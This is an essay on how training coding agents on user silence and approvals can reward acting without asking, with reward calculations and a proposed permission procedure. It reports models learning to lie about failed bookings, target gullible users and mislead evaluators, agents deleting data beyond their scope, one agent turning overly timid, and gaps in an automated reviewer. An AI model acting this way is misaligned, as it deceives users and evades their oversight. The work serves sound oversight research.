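| 17% | 0.9966 | 0.9930 | Narrower |
| 12.5% | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | Neither |
| 5% | 0.9990 | 1.0050 | Wider |

The refusal rates of Anthropic's testers, about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 prompts, lie on either side of this threshold. This is partly because of the numbers chosen here, but it shows that a realistic loss of attention could matter. If users also object to 3 per cent of the actions they want, the threshold rises to 15.5 per cent.

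When q falls from 50 to 5 per cent and the agent switches to the wider action, unwanted actions per 1,000 runs increase from 20 to 100, while objections fall from 10 to 5.

### What training on ratings and judgements has shown

The most relevant experiments trained models on people's judgements of the results, or on other models that predict those judgements. None of them rewarded a model when people said nothing, so they bear on only parts of the argument.

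Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users can't see a fault. In this older experiment, other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The researchers trained the model on these ratings with KTO, then repeated the process with the new version. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as though it had never tried.

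Williams and colleagues then tried using GPT-4o-mini to remove training conversations in which the model behaved harmfully. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, a fault the filter was worse at recognising.

The model could also learn to treat some users differently from others. In a setting where users talked about personal problems, the researchers made only 2 per cent of them "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It identified them from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

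An agent that could recognise inattentive users might do more without asking, but only for them. Suppose half of all users have an objection rate of 50 per cent and the other half 5 per cent. If the agent of the second example can't tell them apart, it faces an average q of 27.5 per cent and does best with the narrower action. If it can, training favours the wider action for the inattentive half. Unwanted actions then rise from 20 to 60 per 1,000 runs, while objections rise only from 5.5 to 7.5. The attentive users, who file most of the reports, see no change. Possible cues include one-word replies, quick approvals and a memory note that the user dislikes questions. Whether a coding agent would learn to use them is unknown.

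Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their results show what training on such feedback can do but don't measure how common the feedback is. They found similar effects in models of up to 27 billion parameters, all from 2024.

### When training makes faults harder to notice

Training can also lower the objection rate, even if users are as careful as before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported such an effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came from either a general model of human preferences or one made for the task. For the programs, it depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

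Then 35 hired readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes per question and ten per program. Their approval rose, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns compare only cases where both versions were wrong, so they approximate q.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers not approved, before | After |
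|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students thought of. Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, since the students spent slightly longer on these programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

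Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasive wording. For the programming tasks, the code cut off about a third of the descriptions.

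Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the relevant text, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they went back to the shortened text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, they didn't see the earlier pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell, so that pattern depended on more than the missing text.

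They did not repeat the study with human judges or rerun the other two settings, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-wrote the study with simulated users, so the disagreement is about how realistic this experiment was. The original figures still describe how people judged those models, but they are evidence mainly about training in which correct work can hardly earn a reward.

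### User ratings in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

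OpenAI's GPT‑4o update did well on the standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

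This case supports the claim that a reward based on users' reactions can change a deployed model's behaviour without trial users objecting. The cause is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. The model's tone changed, but it did not start taking actions that it had previously asked about.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

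Ratings were much lower than average in conversations where the user had acted and recognised the result as a mistake, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. But ratings were still higher than average where users had adopted a false belief, probably because the users hadn't noticed. Users therefore gave lower ratings for harm they could see, as the argument assumes.

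Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on preferences would pass this tendency on. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour, then used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. Picking from more answers didn't substantially change the share of disempowering ones. Raw ratings can therefore favour an answer that a reward built from several sources doesn't. Because users rated whole conversations and saw only one version of each, the study can't show how they would have rated a different answer.

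### What could stop the agent from doing more

A developer can stop rewarding silence by leaving it unlabelled, or can add rewards that don't depend on the user. In the shared-file example, tidying the file earns 0.005 more than leaving it alone. Suppose an independent check finds a share d of the unwanted results of either kind, and each finding carries the same penalty as an objection. Leaving the file alone then earns more if 0.08d is above 0.005, which means the check has to find more than 6.25 per cent of unwanted results. If the developer audits only one run in a hundred but finds every fault in it, the penalty for each finding would have to be more than 6.25 times the penalty for an objection.

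Passing tests can provide such a reward. Cursor describes training its Composer 2.5 model to restore features deleted from real projects, with each project's tests supplying the reward. This favours code that works, whether or not a user would have noticed a fault. But it only penalises what the tests measure. Tidying a shared file may break nothing, and switching off a check may make the tests pass, so this reward can leave overreach unpunished or even encourage it. Cursor says that creating such tasks on a large scale can lead to unexpected ways of cheating. Rewarding the model for staying within the request would address the problem more directly, but the developer would need a reliable way to recognise overreach.

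Users may also look more closely, and so object more often, when more is at stake. If the objection rate for the narrower action in the second example is 5 per cent, the wider one scores lower once its rate exceeds 11 per cent. Most developers in the survey described earlier said they look more closely at riskier permission prompts, but Anthropic's testers still approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, so a higher objection rate can't be taken for granted. Users also can't pay extra attention to an action they don't know about.

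Even if users notice every mistake, an agent can still learn not to ask when every objection carries the same penalty, whether the agent lost a database or worded a comment badly. Suppose an unrequested action destroys data once in 1,000 runs and the user always objects. With a penalty of 1 per objection, the action loses 0.001 on average, less than the 0.01 the agent gains by not stopping to ask. Asking becomes worthwhile only if the penalty for destroyed data is more than ten times the ordinary one.

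Training also can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. If an agent never changes shared settings, it will produce no sessions in which it changed them and the user didn't complain. This protects against actions that are very unlikely at the start, though perhaps less than one might hope. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model's behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic at first in most settings, yet it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds through random variation in its own answers alone.

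### Rewards that make an agent do less

If users seldom object to caution, training can favour it over broader action, as when Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

Kongsilp's shopping experiments, described earlier, also produced inactive agents. Before training, the model bought something in 19 per cent of the test tasks and otherwise mostly ran out of steps. After training on examples chosen by a judge with access to the true outcome, the model bought something in 99 per cent. In the 12 runs whose scores collapsed, it bought something in only 4 per cent. In some of these runs the model had judged its own work, and in others the judge had misclassified polite thanks as praise.

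Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when failed attempts made up a larger share of the training examples (rank correlation −0.81). These runs support the idea that training makes an agent repeat whatever the judge accepts, which here was giving up, though they involved polite thanks rather than silence.

By contrast, sparse correction could make a coding agent bolder if users expect it to finish long tasks. Users are likely to object to an unnecessary question because they can see that the agent has stopped to wait for them, but they may never notice an unnecessary edit. This makes the effect plausible for such products but does not establish its size.

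### No direct evidence from deployed agents

There appears to be no published evidence that training on silence has led a deployed agent to do more without asking. In the best-documented change in a deployed agent trained on users' responses, Cursor's Composer began doing less without asking, until Cursor corrected the reward. Companies rarely publish how they label silence or how often successive versions of their agents act without asking, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the effect is absent.

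Agents do exceed their scope. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, cite a 2026 incident in which a Cursor agent erased the live database of a company called PocketOS and the backup stored beside it. They also tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks with traps. One task was to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

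Such results show what an agent did but not why. An agent may delete too much because it misunderstood the request, because it learned from internet text in which people treat old files as rubbish, or because its training rewarded finished tasks. The surrounding product also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its scope in 1.1 per cent of runs in one product and 27.7 per cent in another. Products that let the agent proceed by default had rates of 5.4 to 27.7 per cent, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Changing a product's settings could therefore increase overreach even if the model stays the same.

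To attribute an agent's overreach to users' silence, a researcher would have to show that the agent overreached less before the training, that the reward depended partly on users not complaining, and that the same training without that part of the reward did not increase overreach.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

A developer can test for the effect by comparing *checkpoints*, saved versions of the model's weights. The simplest comparison is between the checkpoints before and after a round of training on user reactions, but a round usually changes several things at once, as OpenAI's update did. A better test is to train several versions from the same starting point, on the same sessions, and vary only the treatment of silence. Silent sessions are labelled good for one version, left unlabelled for another, and given labels from an audit for a third. *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry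 in Post-trained Assistants* (2026) uses a similar design to study assistants that say more than the user asked for. It keeps the base model, requests and training procedure fixed, and varies only whether the example answers aim to be proportionate, to avoid saying too little, or to say only what is necessary.

Each version should then attempt the same tasks in the same product with the same permissions. Qu and colleagues accept a task only if an agent can finish it without setting off a trap and a scripted overeager agent sets off more traps than a scripted cautious one. Without the first condition, the test would penalise agents for doing what the task requires, and without the second, it couldn't distinguish a bold version from a careful one.

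The wording of the task also matters. Claude Code never exceeded its scope when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but it did so in 17.1 per cent of the same scenarios when Qu and colleagues removed only that statement. A test that always states the limits could therefore miss a change in how the agent behaves when they are unstated, as they usually are, since people rarely list what an agent must not touch. *ScopeBench* (2026) runs each task once with explicit prohibitions and once with a notice that no restrictions apply. A test for widened latitude also needs runs with neither statement. If the agent's behaviour changes only in those runs, it still obeys stated limits but has become worse at inferring them when they are left out.

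The developer should record three things for every run:

- *Unrequested actions.* Qu and colleagues log shell commands and the agent's internal tools separately, because an agent can read or edit a file without using the shell, and they compare the files before and after. When people re-labelled 50 of the runs, the automatic rules had missed none of the overreach.
- *Questions asked.* Some tasks should be ambiguous enough to need a question and others clear enough not to. A version that stops asking needless questions has improved, while one that stops asking necessary ones has gained latitude that nobody gave it.
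- *Faults found by audit.* Reviewers should judge the results without knowing which version produced them. Complaints can't replace this, because a drop in complaints is what the argument predicts when faults become harder to notice.

Together, these measurements distinguish several outcomes that could look alike in a log of complaints:

| Unrequested actions | Necessary questions | Faults found by audit | Likely explanation |
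|---|---|---|---|
| More | Fewer | More | The agent has taken on latitude that it uses badly |
| More | Fewer | No change | The agent does more unasked, without more harm on these tasks |
| Fewer | No change or more | No change, but more unfinished tasks | The agent has become timid |
| No change | No change | More | The agent does the same things, but less well |

The second row doesn't clear the agent, because users may not have authorised the additional actions even if they would like the results.

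If overreach occurs in 5 per cent of runs before training and 8 per cent after, the developer needs about 1,060 independent runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Repeating one task a thousand times isn't a substitute, since the agent may make the same choice every time. Some tasks should also appear twice, once with signs that the user reads every change and once with signs that they don't, in case the agent has learned to tell the difference.

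The most direct test of the argument would be to train agents with simulated users who object to 50, 20, 10 or 5 per cent of unwanted actions, keeping everything else the same. If the argument is right, the agents should do more without asking as the objection rate falls, and with the rewards in the second example the change should come at about 12.5 per cent. If the rate makes no difference, something other than sparse correction is causing the agents to act without asking.

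## Asking for approval so that the answer carries information

A permission prompt provides evidence about what users want only if they answer differently when they don't want the action. By the earlier formula, each approval multiplies the odds that the action is unwanted by (1 − q)/(1 − f), where q is the share of unwanted requests that users refuse and f is the share of wanted requests that they refuse. Getting people to refuse more often therefore helps only if the additional refusals are mainly of unwanted actions.

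### Showing consequences instead of commands

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs, each with 20 volunteers. The first was the conventional prompt. The second added the exact details of the command. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around the effect of the pending action. In the invoice example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether this broke the instruction to send only totals.

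| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Risk after approval, if 5% are unsafe | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 3.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.5% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.9% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.5% | 33.2 s |

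Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the effect of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last design had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. A study would need about 455 independent decisions on unsafe requests per design to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, and this one had 120. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

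Richer requests made approvals more trustworthy but did little to make refusals more informative. If 5 per cent of requests were unsafe, about 22 or 23 per cent of refused requests would be unsafe under any of the four designs, because volunteers who saw more evidence refused more harmless requests as well as more unsafe ones. Over 1,000 requests, 50 of them unsafe, replacing the short description with the consequence-based design would stop about 15 more unsafe actions, but would also block about 55 more harmless ones and take users nearly five more hours. The extra time and blocked actions are easier to justify for a few serious actions than for every command.

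A summary of consequences can also be wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each claim to the recorded events behind it and showing missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating it as safe. They haven't yet tested whether people would notice a false summary.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should also show whether the user can undo the action, and how. They want users to be able to refuse a whole approach as well as a single action. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Separate buttons for "don't read this password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password" would make the limit clearer to the agent and the refusal easier to interpret in the log.

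### Asking about the plan, a step or the result

When an agent asks about its plan, the user can still change the whole task, but the agent may not yet know which commands it will need. Asking about the next step can prevent a specific harm. Asking about the result lets the user judge what happened, but only after the agent has acted. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of plans, so at least some of them use the question about the plan to change the agent's direction.

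In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how often people should check an agent's work during a task. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, the users typically looked from the beginning for the first faulty step, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Checking more often shortens this search but interrupts the user more.

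Their model chooses the checks that minimise the expected total time. In a simplified version where every step succeeds with probability p, the expected time after a check at step i, if the next check comes at step j, is

T(i, j) = c + p^(j−i) V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) (1 − p) [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time for one check, d the time to inspect a step when looking for an error, and r the time to redo a step. V(k) is the shortest expected time from step k to the end. The second term covers the case where everything since the last check is correct. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, that could contain the first error. The model leaves out the time to explain a correction because the user has to explain it no matter when the check happens. A computer works backwards from the last step to find the best schedule.

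Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time on average with intermediate checks (229 seconds) than with a single check at the end (265 seconds). Each check took 38 per cent less time because it covered fewer steps, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29 per cent of the time when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late.

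This evidence is more about efficiency than about whether a user's "yes" is reliable. In the model, a user who checks a faulty result always recognises the fault, but participants in the preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Six of the seven trials in the main experiment contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The model also measures every error by the time needed to redo the work, which doesn't fit an action like deleting a file that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for such actions, however reliable the agent is.

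### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce interruptions is to have users decide once, before the agent starts, what it may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared this approach with two others. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

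The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had decided beforehand which actions could run and which needed an answer from the participants. It let 8 run and referred 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked each time | Automated review | Rules in advance |
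|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every time (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions run and reported feeling about equally in control.

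Most of the rules postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Part of the reason may be that the categories were too broad. Before writing rules, participants answered two example questions about each category. They answered the two differently in 66 of 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose "ask" as the rule. But 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach. They couldn't have known this, since they hadn't seen the day's actions.

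The study doesn't show why people with rules approved more overreach at the prompts. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or seen the prompt as confirmation that the rules were working. The groups differed in when they decided, how general the decisions were and how many prompts they saw, so Yan can compare only the complete designs. The approval rates at prompts are also hard to compare, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it. But this can't explain the difference in total overreach, since all participants faced the same seven actions.

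Recruitment also complicates the comparison, because Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. Among the 94 eligible participants recruited before that addition, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of these participants had written rules.

Overreach is also sometimes welcome. Every participant with rules who saw a prompt about calling the airport to confirm the flight allowed it, and many may have been glad of the call. But participants who had answered "never" to a similar example before the task still approved the action in 24 of the 56 cases where they later saw a prompt. They may have reconsidered or paid less attention, and Yan's data can't show which.

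Participants who answered every time approved 94 per cent of required actions and 40 per cent of overreach. If 5 per cent of an agent's actions were overreach, their approval of an action would lower the chance that it was overreach to 2.2 per cent. In the rules group, an approval at a prompt would lower that chance only to 3.4 per cent, even if participants had approved every required action. An "ask" rule therefore leaves the system relying on the user's answer without improving that answer. Yan suggests showing users examples of the prompts a rule would produce, and offering narrower rules for them to confirm, such as one for messages to a particular person.

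### How many requests a person can judge

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when an agent asks too often. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval, or forbidden, and deliberately included many difficult cases. A language model gave each action a risk score. Actions scoring above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after ℓ requests was

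r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything for the first C requests. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 per cent.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through | The same, if the reviewer saw every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
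| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe in each case. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer's attention declines, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show where the limit is for real people. Turan presents it as a reason to run a human study.

The formula also shows how filtering requests could help. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch about 56 per cent of the dangerous ones. If a filter let 75 requests run and passed on the other 25, including 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would catch that 90 per cent.

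Real people may refuse a much smaller share of dangerous commands, even early in a session. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent at that stage. With reviewers like these, the same filter would stop about 15 per cent of dangerous requests. Asking less often protects the user's attention, but each request must also give the user enough information to judge the action.

Developers can't rely on a single list of right answers to decide which actions an agent should ask about. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one judged 45 safe. People may disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers did, but teams will probably differ on which actions need approval.

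### How long an answer lasts

None of these studies compared different durations for a permission. The safest starting point is to assume that an answer covers only what the user saw. In the system by Hossain and colleagues, an approval applies to the exact action the user reviewed, and the system checks again if the action's details change. A developer could also make the approval depend on the conditions in which the command runs. If the user allowed a reinstall when nobody had edited the packages by hand, a later manual edit should end the permission, even if the command is the same.

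If the user doesn't answer, the agent can wait, stop or go ahead. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user could cancel, and a way to undo the action afterwards. The study didn't test this. Like the time-outs described earlier, a countdown prevents harm only if the user is there to see it, and an undo button helps only if the user notices the change.

### Letting a second model answer

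In Claude Code's auto mode, an action can take one of three routes, as Anthropic describes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. So do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
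3. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and removes tool output because it may contain hostile instructions. Including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the proposed actions, it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

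The reviewer first checks an action against more than twenty default rules about what to block, then looks for exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose to do on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise anything, because it is a question.

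A fast first pass gives only a yes or no, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. On its own, the first pass blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real overreach. With the second pass added, the reviewer blocked 0.4 per cent and missed 17 per cent, the figures given earlier, so Anthropic accepted more missed overreach to get far fewer needless interruptions. If these rates held in general use, the reviewer's approval would lower a 5 per cent risk of overreach to about 0.9 per cent, though the miss rate is uncertain.

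In one of the misjudgements of consent mentioned earlier, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer took this as permission for overwriting the branch's history. In others, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. An automated reviewer, like a learned permission predictor, can therefore mistake a past approval for permission to do something new.

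The second route also doesn't review edits to project files, so if the booking application's time-zone check is a setting in one, the agent could switch it off. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because of this gap.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. If blocks accumulate and no person is available to take over, the run ends. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

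### Human judgements that no longer reach the log

Automated review also changes what a developer can learn from the log. If users answered 1,000 prompts and refused 3 per cent, the log would contain 970 approvals and 30 refusals. In auto mode, it might contain no human answers. Losing the approvals may matter little, since the tester study suggests that such clicks provide hardly any evidence. Losing the refusals matters more because they show which actions a user rejected, and sometimes why.

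The reviewing model's decisions can't replace users' answers. It checks for danger and missing authorisation, so it may allow a harmless change that the user would dislike. Training on its decisions as though they came from users would also teach the agent the reviewer's mistakes.

A developer can recover some of this information by asking users about a small random sample of the actions that ran automatically. If the developer asked about one action in a hundred and each question took about 33 seconds, 1,000 actions would take users less than six minutes. Answering a conventional prompt for all 1,000 would take about four and a half hours at the speed of the volunteers described above. If users said that 10 of 500 sampled actions were unwanted, the developer could estimate that 2 per cent of all automatic actions were unwanted, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. The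 sample has to include actions that the reviewer passed with confidence, or it will miss the reviewer's confident errors.

### A procedure for one coding agent

The following procedure is for the agent in the booking-application session. It assumes the agent works in its own copy of the project, with version control and automated tests. The evidence above supports parts of the procedure, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

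The developer first sorts actions by their effects:

| Effect of the action | When the agent asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within the request, easy to undo, and confined to the agent's copy | It doesn't ask, but lists the change in its final summary | Repairing the date function, running the tests |
| Easy to undo, but involves other files or a further purpose | Once, as part of the plan | Editing the two calling files, correcting the help page |
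| Hard to undo, affects other people, or weakens a safeguard | Every time, just before it acts | Switching off the time-zone check |

The same command can belong in different rows. Before reinstalling the packages, the agent compares them with the project's list of versions. If they match and the listed versions are still available, the reinstall is easy to undo and can go in the plan. If someone has edited them by hand, the agent needs a fresh answer, and the request should contain:

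- *The user's instruction:* fix the failing date test.
- *The action:* delete all installed packages and download them again.
- *The effect:* erase hand-made changes to two packages, with no known backup.
- *What is unknown:* who made those changes, and whether anyone still needs them.

The user can allow the command once, refuse it, or refuse any reinstall during this task. An automated reviewer checks commands and edits to shared settings before they run. It can block an action, but its approval doesn't replace the user's answer where the table requires one.

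**If no answer comes**, the agent doesn't take the action. It leaves the request open, continues with work that doesn't depend on it, and reports at the end what remains unfinished. If no one responds to the plan, the agent makes only the changes in the first row. The log records "no answer" in both cases.

**Permissions expire** when the situation they covered ends. An answer to a plan lasts until the task ends or the agent needs to go beyond the plan. A fresh answer covers one run of the displayed command and lapses if the command or the affected files change first. A rule the user writes applies to one project and ends after 30 days unless the user renews it. The 30-day period is a guess, and the developer should shorten it for broad rules. Refusals last until the end of the task, or longer if the user asks, and a user can withdraw any permission immediately.

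**Training data** should include only answers from users who have agreed to this use, and the label should depend on what the answer shows:

| Event in the log | Use in training |
|---|---|
| User corrects a plan | Prefer the corrected plan to the original |
| User answers a sampled question after seeing the effect | Use the answer as a label |
| User allows or refuses a fresh request | Weight the label by the measured refusal rates |
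| Nobody answers, or an action runs without a request | Leave unlabelled unless an audit judges it |
| Automated reviewer allows or blocks an action | Keep separate from users' judgements |

To set the weights, suppose audits find that 10 per cent of fresh requests are unwanted, and that users refuse 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the wanted ones. An approved action then has a 95 per cent chance of having been wanted, so its label is 0.95. A refused action still has a 60 per cent chance, because wanted requests are so much more common that mistaken refusals outnumber correct ones. Treating every refusal as proof of a bad action would therefore make the agent too cautious. Since users refuse only 15 per cent of requests in this example, it is practical to ask for a short reason each time and use it to correct the label.

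The developer should measure these rates again with planted checks whenever the agent or the wording of the requests changes. If users start refusing unwanted and wanted actions equally often, the developer should stop using their approvals as training labels, although each approval still authorises the command it was given for.
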